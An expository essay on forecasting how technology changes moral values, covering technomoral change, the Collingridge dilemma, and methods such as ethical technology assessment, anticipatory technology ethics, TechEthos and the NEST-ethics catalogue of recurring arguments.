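# Forecasting how technology will change values: anticipatory ethics and axiological futurism

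## What it means to forecast a change in values

New technologies sometimes help to change people's moral beliefs, norms or practices. Philosophers call this technomoral change. Researchers in two overlapping fields try to anticipate such changes. While engineers are still developing a technology, researchers in anticipatory ethics combine ethical analysis with forecasting to identify the moral questions it will raise. Axiological futurism, a younger and more speculative field, is the study of how human values could change.

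The usual example of technology changing values is the contraceptive pill, which reached the Netherlands around 1963. In *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, the Dutch philosopher Swierstra (2013) writes that the prevailing morality then allowed sex only between spouses and only to have children. Abortion was a crime, and lawyers considered rape within marriage logically impossible. A few decades later, Dutch society accepted sex before marriage, couples planned their children, women's sexual autonomy was a firm principle, and marital rape was a punishable offence. A forecaster needs separate terms for these different kinds of change.

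### Values, norms, attitudes and axiologies

A value is something people hold to be good or worth protecting, such as privacy, equality or health. A norm is a rule of conduct. According to Swierstra, a value gives the "why" of a norm, and a norm gives the "how" of a value. For example, the norm of keeping one's promises serves the value of trust. A moral attitude is a person's approval or disapproval of some kind of conduct, and is what pollsters can most easily measure. An axiology is a whole set of values that covers what counts as good or bad, whose good counts, and what ranks above what.

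All four changed in the Dutch case. People who had disapproved of sex before marriage and came to accept it changed their attitude. The norm against it weakened. Chastity, the value behind the norm, came to matter less and sexual autonomy more, which also changed the ranking of values in the prevailing axiology. An axiology can also change in whose good it covers. In *Axiological Futurism*, the legal philosopher Danaher suggests that the end of slavery and votes for women can be read either as widening the circle of beings who matter morally or as ranking people already inside it more equally.

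Norms can change while values stay the same. Swierstra remembers when a good host offered guests cigarettes; today the offer would shock them. People still value hospitality, and they already valued health then, but X-rays and cancer statistics have since shown them what smoking does. A forecaster who counted the loss of this custom as a change in values would have mistaken a change in norms for a change in values.

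*Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) describes six mechanisms by which technology alters morality, which fall into a few main groups. A technology can add options. Once mechanical ventilators could keep a body going after the brain had stopped, doctors could preserve organs for transplant and had to decide whether they should. A technology can also change how difficult or risky an action is. By estimates that Danaher and Sætra cite, effective contraception cut the yearly risk of unwanted pregnancy from upwards of 85 per cent to under 5, which largely removed one old reason for the taboo on sex outside marriage. Technology can change relationships, by making new ones possible or by shifting power and expectations within existing ones, as when the smartphone led employers to expect replies in the evening. It can change what people perceive, as ultrasound did by showing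 parents the fetus as a separate being and a possible patient. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to this scheme, adds new concepts to the list, such as "brain death" and "reproductive autonomy", through which medical technologies had their moral effects. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022) think such accounts leave out the uncertainty about right and wrong that a new technology creates and the moral inquiry that follows.

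### Judging tomorrow's technology by today's values

People who assess new technologies have mostly studied what Swierstra calls hard impacts, rather than changes in values. A hard impact is an effect that people can measure, that nearly everyone recognises as a harm, and whose cause they can identify, such as a medicine making patients ill or a reactor exploding. A soft impact is an effect on roles, norms, identities or values. People have worried about soft impacts since at least Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates complains that writing will weaken memory and give the masses access to knowledge meant for their natural rulers.

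A change in values meets none of the criteria for a hard impact. It is difficult to count, people disagree about whether it is a harm, and the technology is rarely the only cause. Swierstra and te Molder (2012), in *Risk and Soft Impacts*, argue that policymakers set such effects aside for this reason, because risks seem objective while other concerns seem emotional or partisan. Swierstra said that 99 per cent of public attention in the debate on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, went to toxicity and environmental damage. The figure is surely rhetorical, but the imbalance was real.

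Ignoring changes in values can reverse the verdict of an assessment. An assessor who held the dominant Dutch morality of 1963 would have counted "more sex before marriage" as a harm of the pill. A generation later, many assessors would have counted it as a gain in freedom or not thought it worth mentioning. Swierstra points out that promoters and opponents of a technology usually both judge it by current morality, arguing over whether it will serve or threaten existing values. Danaher similarly complains that many writers on the future imagine enormous technological change but hardly any change in what people care about.

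Even a purely factual forecast can fail if it assumes that values will stay the same. Most Dutch general practitioners had discouraged contraceptives because earlier methods often failed and the doctors did not want to share responsibility for the abortions that followed. The pill was reliable, so the same concern now gave them a reason to prescribe it. *Understanding value change* (van de Poel, 2022), drawing on the work of the Dutch researcher Ketting, reports that the abortion rate hardly changed, although a more reliable contraceptive would have been expected to lower it. Ketting's explanation is that people had come to see pregnancy as something to plan, and so were less willing to accept an accidental one. A forecast that held that attitude constant would have predicted too few abortions.

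A forecast that values will change does not imply that the later values are better, or that an assessor should adopt them in advance. Danaher notes that foresight is useful even to someone convinced that present morality is correct, since that person will want to protect it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described a problem of timing that later writers named after him. Early in the life of a technology, people can still steer it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The philosopher Brey (2017), in *Ethics of Emerging Technology*, describes the same problem for emerging technologies, meaning those still in research or early development, with few products and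 users. The chance to intervene is best at this stage, but the data are poorest. Once companies have spent billions on one design and society has organised itself around it, the technology is very hard to change fundamentally.

Collingridge's remedies focused more on staying able to correct mistakes than on predicting better. He advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open, prefer technologies whose performance tolerates error, and be wary of systems that depend on a few very large units. Genus and Stirling find that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his argument. Van de Poel similarly argues that because nobody can fully foresee how values will change, designers should make technologies that people can adjust later.

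Value change makes the dilemma worse for both early and late assessments of a technology. Someone assessing it early doesn't know its effects or the standards by which people will eventually judge them. By the time the effects are known, assessors may have grown up with the technology and acquired some of those standards because of it.

### Issue forecasts, value forecasts and moral judgements

An issue forecast is a prediction that a technology will raise a certain moral question. Brey's examples are that a technology is likely to lead to uses that harm privacy, or that it may lead to morally unacceptable military applications. Anyone making such a forecast assumes that people will still care about privacy and the limits of war much as they do now. A value forecast is a prediction of how people's values or moral attitudes will have changed by some date.

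A forecaster can correctly predict that people will object to a technology and still be unable to predict how it will change their values. Swierstra discusses a capsule of artificial blood, sold in parts of Asia and then in the Middle East, that lets a bride appear to be a virgin. It was easy to foresee that religious authorities would object. But Swierstra thinks it is hard to determine, even with the product on the market, whether the capsule undermines the norm of virginity by letting women break it without punishment or prolongs the norm by sparing everyone an open confrontation.

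Both kinds of forecast differ from a judgement about what people ought to think. When the pill arrived, Dutch religious authorities warned that it would loosen sexual morals. That forecast was right, but most of Swierstra's readers would presumably reject the authorities' judgement that the change would be a corruption. Danaher and Sætra separate forecasts from such judgements by studying only "social morality", meaning what people believe and how they act, and by taking no position on whether moral truth itself ever changes. Van de Poel distinguishes descriptive accounts, which explain why a change in values occurred, from normative accounts, which assess it as progress, as regress, as morally neutral, or as something nobody can yet judge.

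### What a testable value forecast must specify

The forecast "Values will become more liberal" can hardly fail, because almost any outcome would fit it. A forecaster in 1963 could have taken more risk by predicting that if Dutch doctors prescribed the pill freely by 1970, the share of Dutch adults who found sex before marriage acceptable would rise by at least 20 percentage points by 1985. This invented forecast specifies whose values will change, which value, the direction, the date and the condition. Each of these is harder to specify than it seems.

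A forecast of changing values can be about what individuals privately hold or what they believe everyone around them expects. Van de Poel calls the first personal values and the second social values, and uses an example from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri to show how far they can diverge. In Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso, surveys find low support for female genital cutting, yet the practice is widespread, in part because people do not know that others dislike it too. In Yemen, support is higher than prevalence, at 41 per cent compared with 22.6 per cent. In the Netherlands, personal values seem to have started shifting before the contraceptive pill arrived, while the dominant social norm had not yet changed, so a forecaster who measured only the norm would have missed the best available clue.

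Naming the value that will change is also difficult, because people tend to endorse much the same values when asked. Swierstra observes that they differ over which value takes priority when values conflict. A usable forecast therefore refers to a specific question or choice. What can be forecast also depends on the forecaster's theory. In the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's influential account, there are ten basic human values and only their relative importance can change, so someone who accepts it could not forecast a new value.

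A technology can shift values in the opposite direction to the one common sense suggests. The economist Marina Adshade, whose analysis Danaher and Sætra summarise, argues that reliable contraception helped to remove the shame of having children outside marriage, although it might have been expected to make such births rarer and more shameful. Once sex outside marriage had become acceptable, some couples used no contraception or found that it failed, and as more unmarried people had children, doing so came to look normal.

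The theories that van de Poel reviews disagree widely about how quickly values change. Geert Hofstede, who compared national cultures, held that cultural values change only over 50 to 100 years or after an extreme external event. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart held that people form their values mainly before adulthood, so a society's values change as one generation replaces another. Other researchers have found faster shifts, for instance after the financial crisis. If the slower estimates are closer to the truth, forecasters of value change must look decades ahead, but Brey thinks foresight about technology is more reliable over one to five years than over thirty.

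The condition matters because the technology may never arrive, and because values may change without it. Van de Poel is cautious about how much of the change in values to attribute to the pill. Condoms had existed since the Middle Ages, but the pill was less taboo because women took it separately from any sexual act, and sometimes for medical reasons. By 1976 some 40 per cent of Dutch women used it, and it seems unlikely that all of them wanted looser morals. Personal values were also already changing, so a forecaster could have predicted the values of 1985 correctly by extending that trend, without learning anything about the pill's effect on them.

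A forecast that meets all these conditions still has to beat the no-change benchmark, the forecast that opinion will stay as it is. Where opinion moves slowly, that lazy guess is often close. Let *b* be the share of people who approve of something today, *f* the forecast share and *y* the share that pollsters eventually find. A simple measure of skill is

1 − |*f* − *y*| / |*b* − *y*|

which is positive when the forecast came closer than the benchmark and negative when it did worse. Suppose that 30 per cent approve today, the forecaster expects 50, and the outcome is 38. The forecaster had the direction right and missed by 12 points; the person who expected nothing to happen missed by 8. The skill score is −0.5. If opinion does not move at all, the benchmark is perfect and nobody can beat it.

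Many people in the field do not attempt such forecasts. Danaher wants to map the range of values people could come to hold, without claiming to predict precisely, and Brey reports that foresight analysts now usually describe plausible or possible futures. This aim is defensible, but it makes failure harder to detect.

### A short chronology

- 1960s: researchers in the United States forecast which values Americans would hold in 2000.
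- 1980: Collingridge sets out the dilemma of control and argues for decisions that people can correct.
- Late 1980s: research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) takes shape around the Human Genome Project, the effort to map human DNA.
- 2006: Palm and Hansson propose ethical technology assessment, a checklist for technologies in development.
- 2007: Swierstra and Rip publish an inventory of the arguments that recur in debates on new technology.
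- 2009–2010: Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink develop scenarios in which technology and morality change each other.
- 2012: Brey presents anticipatory technology ethics, which joins ethical analysis to forecasts at three levels of a technology.
- Early 2010s: responsible research and innovation, an approach that asks researchers to anticipate effects and respond to the public, enters European research policy.
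- Around 2020: social scientists begin to forecast moral opinion statistically.
- 2021: Danaher proposes axiological futurism as a systematic study of possible future values.
- 2020s: researchers start to use AI systems to forecast changes in values.

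## Checklists and levels of analysis: ethical technology assessment and anticipatory technology ethics

The simplest way to forecast a moral question is to describe a technology in development, compare it with a list of things people already value, and look for conflicts. Ethicists began writing procedures for doing this in the mid-2000s. They built on technology assessment, which took shape in the 1970s. Analysts in that field study how new technologies affect industry, the environment and society, and advise on how to steer them. Nielsen, Gurzawska and Brey (2015), in *Ethical Impact Assessment and Conventional Impact Assessment*, recount that technology assessors usually tried to stay neutral about values. Assessors also gradually lost much of their early confidence that they could predict long-term effects.

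### Nine questions for developers

Palm and Hansson (2006), in *The case for ethical technology assessment (eTA)*, wanted ethicists to find the adverse effects of a technology while its developers could still change it. They proposed a continuous dialogue with the developers instead of a single evaluation at one point in time. The ethicist learns from the engineers what the technology does, takes its probable social effects from existing technology assessments, and compares both with accepted moral principles. Where a feature conflicts with a principle, the ethicist raises the matter with designers or policymakers. A checklist of nine items guides the search:

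1. How information spreads and who uses it
2. Who gains control, influence or power
3. Effects on how people meet and keep in touch
4. Privacy
5. Sustainability
6. Human reproduction
7. Justice, including questions of gender and minorities
8. Relations between countries
9. Effects on human values

Suppose a company is developing a camera to monitor elderly people at home. Under the first item, an ethicist might ask who receives the footage; under the second, whether relatives or insurers gain power over the person on film; and under the third, whether the family will visit less often. Other items, such as human reproduction, would probably raise no concerns. The ethicist can ask these questions without settling on a moral theory, and Palm and Hansson wanted the method to stay open to different ones.

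They also looked only a short way ahead. They disowned any "crystal ball ambitions", according to Nielsen and colleagues, and offered a low-effort way to examine what is already known about a technology. An ethicist could use it to identify issues and pass them on to people with time for a full assessment. Hansson is similarly cautious in a later work, *Ethics and technology assessment* (2024). He complains that ethicists have often concentrated on unrealistic scenarios with little practical relevance, and recommends that they learn from technology assessors, who stick to reasonably plausible developments.

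Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, calls eTA one of the first ethical approaches aimed at emerging technologies, but finds its procedure vague. Palm and Hansson do not specify in detail what an ethicist should learn from developers, how to learn it, or how to use it in an ethical analysis. Brey also thinks the nine-item checklist is too short, and that it omits autonomy, human dignity, informed consent and distributive justice. The complaint about justice is debatable, since the seventh item mentions it, but the other omissions are more serious. For example, an ethicist who kept strictly to the nine items could assess the home camera without asking whether the person it films had consented.

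### Objections to any fixed list

Kiran, Oudshoorn and Verbeek, in *Beyond checklists*, doubt that a longer list would help. Their examples come from telecare, in which nurses and doctors follow patients at a distance through communication technology. An assessor who looks only for adverse effects will overlook good ones. For example, telecare nurses often cannot see their patients, which keeps them from judging patients hastily by their appearance. A general list also hides differences between users. Some heart patients refused to use a portable heart monitor at work or on public transport because its beeps would have revealed their condition to everyone around them, while elderly patients with poor hearing could not hear the beeps of their telecare devices.

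Kiran and colleagues have a more fundamental objection to the fixed checklist. They argue that an ethicist cannot stand outside a technology and judge it by established principles, because technologies help to shape those principles. For example, once telecare is in use, nurses and patients start to revise their idea of good care. An assessor who judged telecare by the standards of face-to-face consultations might condemn it as cold, while its users were finding that care at a distance can also be warm.

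This criticism is only partly fair to Palm and Hansson. They evidently expected values to change, since the ninth item on their checklist is the impact on human values, and Nielsen and colleagues quote Palm and Hansson's view that the moral framework has to develop "hand in hand with technology development". But the checklist includes no method for working out which values will change or in which direction.

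Kiran and colleagues propose replacing the checklist with ethical-constructive technology assessment, which they describe as accompanying a technology more than assessing it. The aim is to work out how a technology could play a desirable part in people's lives, rather than whether to allow it, as a conventional assessor would. Designers, users and policymakers first imagine how a device will alter what people do and perceive. They then judge which of those influences are desirable, and the designers can build those in. The work continues after the device reaches its users, and it also covers people who refuse the device. Mobile phones, for example, created an expectation that everyone can be reached at all times, and people without one feel that pressure too.

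Deliberately designing such influences may look like social engineering. Kiran and colleagues reply that every technology influences people anyway, so ignoring the influence is irresponsible. That seems reasonable. They also take changing values more seriously than Palm and Hansson do, but their alternative offers little as a forecasting method. They concede that there is no established method for anticipating the specific soft impacts of a technology under development, and they do not claim that their theory can predict the future. They rely on guided imagination for the forecasting.

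### Longer lists and larger surveys

Other researchers kept the checklist and tried to improve it. In ethical impact assessment, which David Wright proposed around 2010 for information technology, the list is longer and each value comes with questions for the developer. Wright grouped the values under four principles familiar from medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Under "universal service", for instance, developers must answer whether all citizens will have access to the service and whether anyone will train people who lack computer skills. Bhalla, Cannizzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancement of Ethical Frameworks and Outline of Detailed Ethics Framework*, set out the procedure in six steps:

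1. Decide whether the project needs an assessment.
2. Plan the assessment.
3. Identify the ethical impacts, in consultation with stakeholders.
4. Evaluate those impacts, again with stakeholders.
5. Devise remedies and carry them out.
6. Review and audit the assessment.

SATORI, a research project funded by the European Commission, wrote the method into a European pre-standard for the ethics assessment of research. But Brey (2012), in *Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT*, points out that Wright does not explain where the participants should get their knowledge of future products and uses. The method therefore suits a project with a design specification and a known setting better than a technology still in the laboratory.

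ETICA, an EU project on the ethics of emerging information technologies, had a wider scope. Its researchers picked eleven technologies that they expected to develop significantly within 10 to 15 years, among them artificial intelligence, robotics, cloud computing and virtual reality. They lacked the resources to do their own futures research, so they mostly relied on what other people had written. They extracted ethical issues from government documents, scientific reports and companies' published visions of the future. They also used bibliometrics, the statistical analysis of publications, to find which ethical concepts appeared with which technologies in the academic literature on the ethics of technology.

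The ethical analysis had three stages. In the identification stage, the researchers made a matrix that matched each technology, and the products and uses they expected from it, with the relevant moral concerns. For robots, they looked separately at household helpers, companions and soldiers, and also recorded general issues, such as the threat to privacy from a robot's sensors. For AI, they listed gaps in responsibility, the moral worth of machines, the replacement of humans, privacy, surveillance and the digital divide, all of which people still argue about. In the evaluation stage they ranked the issues, and in the governance stage they wrote recommendations for policymakers.

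Brey calls ETICA possibly the most elaborate approach of its time, but doubts that it counts as futures research. Most of the texts it drew on were by authors who had not used any forecasting method. The ETICA team assumed that writing on future technologies, taken together, gives the most reliable picture of the future available. Brey would have preferred the team to check individual predictions before relying on them, and grants that it did so for some.

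Another weakness of bibliometrics as a forecasting tool is that it can only find issues that ethicists have already written about. Some of its findings are also uninformative. In the summary of the results that Bhalla and colleagues reproduce, privacy appears under at least seven of the eleven technologies. A prediction that a new information technology will raise privacy questions is nearly always right, but a designer will learn little from it.

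### Anticipatory technology ethics

Brey designed anticipatory technology ethics (ATE) to combine the breadth of ETICA with better forecasting. He started from a choice between two ways of handling an unknown future. In the generic approach, ethicists discuss only issues that will arise however a technology develops. For example, people knew early on that nuclear energy would produce radioactive waste, whatever the reactor design, and that genetic engineering would involve altering genetic material. In the forecasting approach, ethicists also predict particular devices and their uses. They might predict that doctors will use nanoparticles to deliver drugs to precise places in the body, then examine the questions of confidentiality and consent this would raise.

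The generic approach is more reliable, but it misses every issue that depends on a particular product or use. Forecasts can uncover those issues, but when they are wrong, ethicists spend time on problems that never arise. Brey chooses forecasting because it can reveal many more issues, to the extent that the forecasts are reliable. ATE keeps the generic questions as the first of three levels of analysis.

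| Level | What the ethicist examines | Kinds of moral issue | Where knowledge of the future comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | A collection of techniques with a common purpose or common features, such as nuclear technology | Inherent features; consequences of nearly every product or use; foreseeable risks | Engineers |
| Artifact | Products and procedures based on the technology, such as reactors or food irradiation | Inherent features; consequences of nearly every use; foreseeable risks | Existing forecasts and technology assessments; expert surveys and round tables |
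| Application | A particular use of an artifact, or a way of setting it up for that use | The purpose of the use; side effects on users; effects on other people | The same sources, with users, purposes and settings varied |

At the technology level, altering DNA is an inherent feature of genetic engineering, and nuclear waste is a consequence of nuclear energy. The "grey goo" scenario, in which tiny robots copy themselves uncontrollably, is a foreseeable risk. The same distinctions apply to artifacts. A video game's content may degrade people, a petrol car emits greenhouse gases in almost any use, and a smartphone carries the risk that someone will track its owner.

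The questions change at the application level because the ethicist knows who is using the artifact and what for. Using in vitro fertilisation to help older women become pregnant is controversial, although the procedure itself no longer causes much controversy. Violent computer games might make some players more aggressive while leaving others unaffected. A factory's emissions can harm neighbours who never use its products. Brey warns against assuming that the most general issues are the most important. For example, the specific problems of nuclear weapons probably matter more than any fundamental objection to nuclear technology itself.

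Brey thinks ethicists can usually do without futures research at the technology level, because engineers know best what defines a technology and which techniques may come next. For artifacts and applications, he recommends that ethicists start with published forecasts, then question a wider group that includes historians and sociologists of technology and marketing experts. Company visions and even science fiction can supply ideas, provided someone checks whether they are feasible. If these sources yield too little, ethicists may have to do their own futures study.

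A thorough study would examine what each technique could do in combination with others, for example what new tissues might come from combining nanomaterials with tissue engineering. It would look for uses in areas such as health care, food, transport and defence, and estimate whether people would want the resulting products and whether anyone could supply them. The ideal result is a prediction of future products and uses, with dates. Brey admits that there is no secure method for making such a prediction, because the work takes imagination, and that even a good study will miss many products and predict some that never appear.

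The ethical analysis starts with an identification stage. To compare a value with a device, the ethicist first has to operationalise the value, which means stating the real-world conditions under which people have it or lack it. Privacy of information, for instance, is a person's right to control access to information about themselves. The ethicist can then check whether a forecast device would leave people with that control. The ATE checklist supplies the values, in four groups:

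- **Harms and risks**, from bodily and psychological harm to harm to the environment and society.
- **Rights**, including freedom, autonomy, dignity, privacy, property and the rights of animals.
- **Justice**, including equal treatment, fairness between rich and poor countries, and fairness between generations.
- **Well-being and the common good**, including happiness, friendship, democracy and cultural diversity.

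The list fills the gaps that Brey found in eTA, but Brey accepts that no list is complete. Few lists would include rights for robots, though some writers on robot ethics have proposed them. Ethicists should therefore also search the literature, ask stakeholders what they value, and consult their own moral intuitions.

In the evaluation stage, the ethicist judges how important each issue is, how likely it is to become significant in society, and where values conflict. Three optional stages can follow, in which the ethicist passes the results to designers, assigns responsibilities to the people involved, or advises policymakers on governance.

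### A smart home at three levels

Brey illustrates the method with ambient intelligence, in which sensors and computers throughout a space detect people and respond to their behaviour and apparent wishes. Smart homes are the most familiar example, and researchers also expected to use the technology in hospitals, cars and classrooms.

At the technology level, the ethicist looks for features that nearly every such system will have, which doesn't require predicting a particular product. The computer scientist Marc Langheinrich had already identified four that affect privacy: the systems are everywhere, are invisible, sense what people do, and amplify memory. Invisibility makes sensing worse for privacy, because people who do not notice a device cannot know that it is collecting data about them.

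Ethicists use forecasts at the artifact level. Futures researchers can start from technical trends, from an area of life such as the home, or from human needs. Their studies of ambient intelligence in the home included interactive bathroom mirrors, refrigerators that automatically track and order food, and stereos that choose music to suit the mood of the people in the room. Another forecast was a device with cameras and advanced AI that recognises complex emotions or intentions. Such a device raises a privacy question wherever anyone installs it, because of what it can detect. Using the operational definition of privacy, an ethicist would ask whether the people in the room can control who learns what they feel.

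At the application level, the ethicist considers different users and settings. A device that makes decisions for its owner can ask for the owner's informed consent, and for most adults that may be enough. Young children and adults without mental capacity cannot give informed consent, so in a home where they live the same device raises a new problem, which an ethicist who stopped at the artifact level would miss.

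The next step is evaluation. If a system builds profiles of people's behaviour, the ethicist considers how serious the loss of privacy is, what could justify it, and how privacy conflicts with other values such as security and well-being. Designers might respond by storing less personal data, encrypting what they store and asking for consent. Designers could be responsible for protecting privacy, and users for watching for threats to it. Policymakers might regulate the design and use of the devices.

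A later EU project, SIENNA, which worked on human genomics, human enhancement and human–machine interaction, revised ATE and widened the artifact level to "products". Umbrello, Bernstein and colleagues (2023), in *From speculation to reality*, illustrate the revised version with an autonomous drone. As a product of AI, the drone raises questions of accountability, transparency and bias whatever its use. When an army uses it in war, people must also ask whether an attack is proportionate, whether the drone can tell soldiers from civilians, and whether a machine should make life-and-death decisions.

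### What TechEthos changed

The most thorough trial of ATE took place in TechEthos, an EU project that ran from 2021 to 2023 and studied climate engineering, neurotechnologies and digital extended reality, which includes virtual reality. Umbrello and colleagues, who worked on the project, found four gaps in the original method:

- Foresight activities needed a more central place.
- The method relied mainly on experts and gave the public little part.
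- It did not explain how different time horizons affect the results.
- It concentrated on negative effects.

The last criticism needs some qualification, because well-being is one of the four groups on Brey's checklist. But at the identification stage the ethicist looks for negative impacts on these values, so benefits have no obvious place in the analysis.

They also had trouble applying the three levels consistently to such different technologies. In their version, the ethicist starts with a family of technologies, such as climate engineering, and moves down to a technology within it, such as carbon capture and storage. The ethicist then moves down to techniques, applications and specific use cases, such as machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air at a particular industrial site. At each level, the ethicist asks about the main goals, the side effects on users and non-users,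 and the morally controversial developments that might follow if people used the technology for other purposes.

Two changes of wording matter more for forecasting. The TechEthos researchers replaced "likely" consequences with "desirable or undesirable" ones, and "likely futures" with "plausible futures". They argued that a statement about likelihood raises the question of who considers the outcome likely, on what evidence and with what motives. So they wrote contrasting scenarios, each internally consistent, and used them to draw out different people's views. They also studied the stories that people tell about technology, such as "the rich get richer, the poor get poorer", because much moral judgement never takes the form of an explicit principle. The revised analysis has six steps:

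1. Describe the technology and its uses.
2. Examine the philosophical questions behind it, such as whether material reality is preferable to virtual reality.
3. Identify the values and principles involved.
4. Analyse the stories people tell, to bring out both clear concerns and hidden assumptions.
5. Study the main stakeholders ethnographically.
6. Turn the results into questions for designers, such as who profits when a virtual reality system changes its users' behaviour.

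The changes make ATE more open to people outside the expert community. The point about motives is also fair, since companies and their critics both have reasons to call an outcome likely. But if a scenario never happens, that doesn't show it was implausible, so the project made the method's results harder to test by giving up likelihood.

TechEthos then combined the revised ATE with ethical impact assessment and futures studies in the TechEthos Anticipatory Ethics Matrix. Bhalla and colleagues present the matrix as a set of activities that assessors can carry out in any order: describing the technology, investigating the beliefs behind the ethical issues, identifying values, assessing impacts, building scenarios, and studying the companies and other stakeholders. To find companies for an ethnographic study, for example, assessors can search LinkedIn and then examine the companies' websites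 and videos. The project also used a game to learn which values matter to citizens, including people from under-represented groups.

When the team consulted the public, people worried less about the technologies themselves than about who is responsible for introducing and overseeing them, according to a project summary from CORDIS, the EU's information service on research results. The team had not expected this to be so clear. Experts working through a checklist might well have emphasized something else.

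Bhalla, Brooks and colleagues (2025) published a journal version of the matrix, which they now call a model, in *An Ethical Framework for Emerging Technologies*. They had compared existing frameworks on eight criteria, including whether anyone had used the framework, whether it looked to the future, and how one could measure its effectiveness. The last criterion is the hardest to meet, because someone would have to record the issues an assessment predicts and return years later to count how many arose and how many others it missed.

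### Why a list of values cannot forecast values

All of these methods can produce issue forecasts. An ethicist takes a description of a technology and a list of values, and identifies where the technology conflicts with the values. Because the list stays fixed throughout, these methods cannot be used to predict whether people in 2050 will care less about privacy or value something that is not on today's list.

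People who live in smart homes might come to resent the sensors and demand rooms without them, or they might grow up with the sensors and not mind them. An ethicist using ATE would correctly give the same warning about privacy in both cases, because in both the residents lack control over information about themselves. A value forecaster would have to decide which outcome was more likely, and would need evidence about how living with sensors affects people's attitudes. The experts in ATE forecast products and their uses, rather than changes in these attitudes.

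Brey deliberately leaves out changes in values. The aim of ATE is to identify the issues that deserve attention, and Brey criticises scenario writers for predicting public moral debates, because those debates can neglect important issues or rest on misunderstandings. The choice is defensible, since an issue can be serious even if nobody is protesting about it. But it is harder to maintain in the evaluation stage, where the ethicist must estimate how likely an issue is to become significant in society. That likelihood depends partly on what people will care about by then, and Brey offers no method for estimating what they will care about.

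Consulting more people does not solve the problem either. The citizens who took part in TechEthos could report what they value now, and they showed a wider range of values than experts alone would have. The project's scenarios were set about 20 years ahead and had a "value dimension", so participants could imagine people with other priorities. But the researchers chose the scenarios for their contrasts and did not estimate which set of values was most likely.

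Brey suggests special lists for particular purposes, such as one of Asian values or one of conservative values. In principle, an ethicist could also use a list of the values that people might hold in 2050 to identify the conflicts that those people would see, including some that nobody notices today. But somebody would first have to forecast which values belong on the list.

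## Predicting moral debates from recurring arguments

In 2007 Swierstra and Arie Rip, a scholar of science and technology, proposed that moral arguments about new technologies are largely predictable. Critics had complained that public discussions of nanotechnology produced reports so general that they could have been about any new technology, and had questioned whether the discussions were worth holding. Swierstra and Rip took this generality as evidence that people argue about new and emerging science and technology (NEST) in much the same ways, whatever the technology. They called these recurring arguments NEST-ethics and catalogued them.

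### From routine to controversy

Swierstra and Rip distinguish "morality" from "ethics". Morality consists of routines that people follow without noticing them. Most people never decide against murdering an annoying colleague, because the idea doesn't occur to them. Such routines began as deliberate answers to a conflict or to a question about how to live. Ethics is what people do when they reopen those questions and argue about them. They call settled morality "cold" and contested ethics "hot". In the debates of 2007, health and safety were cold values, while the use of embryonic stem cells was a hot issue.

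A new technology can turn an unquestioned routine into a controversy. Nightclubs in Barcelona and Rotterdam, for example, offered regular visitors a chip under the skin that identified them and let them pay for drinks. Few people had needed an opinion on such implants before, but now they could argue about what sort of identity they wanted and how large a part a company should play in it.

### Arguments about technology in general

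Some stock arguments are about technology in general, so people can use them before anyone knows what a particular invention will do. For example, determinists argue that a technology will arrive whatever people decide, while voluntarists argue that people can steer it. *Introduction to the Ethics of New and Emerging Science and Technology*, a later version of the inventory, treats this dispute as a preliminary to the others, because moral assessment has little point if nobody can influence the outcome.

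Determinists often argue that if we do not build a technology, our competitors will. Promoters of nanotechnology told funders and the public that nobody could stop its development, but they were less fatalistic about their own part. The nanotechnology researcher Vicki Colvin told the US Congress in 2003 that public reactions to new technologies tend to go from "wow" to "yuck", and that her field could avoid this by learning from the mistakes of biotechnology. Critics can be determinists too. For example, one focus group member was sure that new technology would "get out of the cage".

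A second dispute is about novelty. Promoters call a technology revolutionary to attract money and allies. Critics reply that if it is so new, nobody can know what it will do. The promoters then play down the novelty, saying, for example, that nanotechnology only makes things smaller and faster, and that soot has always contained nanoparticles. This argument from precedent implies that anyone who accepts the old technology should accept the new one. Critics can reverse it by arguing that if cloning farm animals treats living things too much like commodities, then perhaps the factory farming that people already accept does too.

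Two further arguments are about how technology changes morality. According to the habituation argument, people object to a technology now but will adjust their morals once they are used to it. Its supporters cite the contraceptive pill, the first trains, and in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which seemed miraculous or monstrous when the first IVF baby was born and is now ordinary. According to the moral corruption argument, it is dangerous that people will adjust. In its slippery slope form, a harmless use today leads step by step to an immoral one later. In its colonisation form, a technology spreads from a place where it belongs to places where it doesn't, as when sensors that help hospital patients end up turning everyone's daily life into a medical matter.

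Both sides therefore forecast that values will change in the same direction, but they disagree about whether the change would be good. The forecast is weaker than it looks because its supporters choose examples in which people got used to the technology. They leave out cases such as genetically modified crops, where promoters and opponents had reached an impasse that nanotechnologists were anxious not to repeat.

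### Arguments about a particular technology

The remaining arguments fall into four families, according to the moral standard behind them.

| Family | Typical argument in favour | Typical argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | The technology will reduce hunger or disease | The promise is unrealistic, or the harm outweighs the benefit |
| Rights and duties | People have a duty to relieve suffering and a right to choose for themselves | The technology violates someone's rights, such as privacy |
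| Justice | The benefits will eventually reach the poor | The gap between rich and poor will widen |
| The good life | Creating technology is part of human nature | People should respect natural limits and not play God |

Critics can contest a promised benefit in three ways. First, they can doubt that it will arrive. When optimists predicted that a chip implant would one day teach people French, sceptics pointed to the comical results of translation software. Second, critics can accept the benefit but argue that the drawbacks outweigh it, as they did over the possible toxicity of nanoparticles. Third, they can deny that it is a benefit at all. Many deaf people, who have their own language and culture, rejected the promise that cochlear implants would let the deaf hear. This third kind of objection matters most for a value forecast, because better data about the technology cannot settle it.

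The standard replies to an argument from rights are to rank another principle higher, to deny that the principle applies, or to apply the same principle differently. Someone who accepts that killing human beings is wrong might deny that an embryo less than two weeks old is a human being. Freedom of choice seems to favour letting parents enhance their children, but an opponent can also use it to argue against enhancement, because other parents might then have to enhance their own children so that they can compete, and would lose the freedom to refuse.

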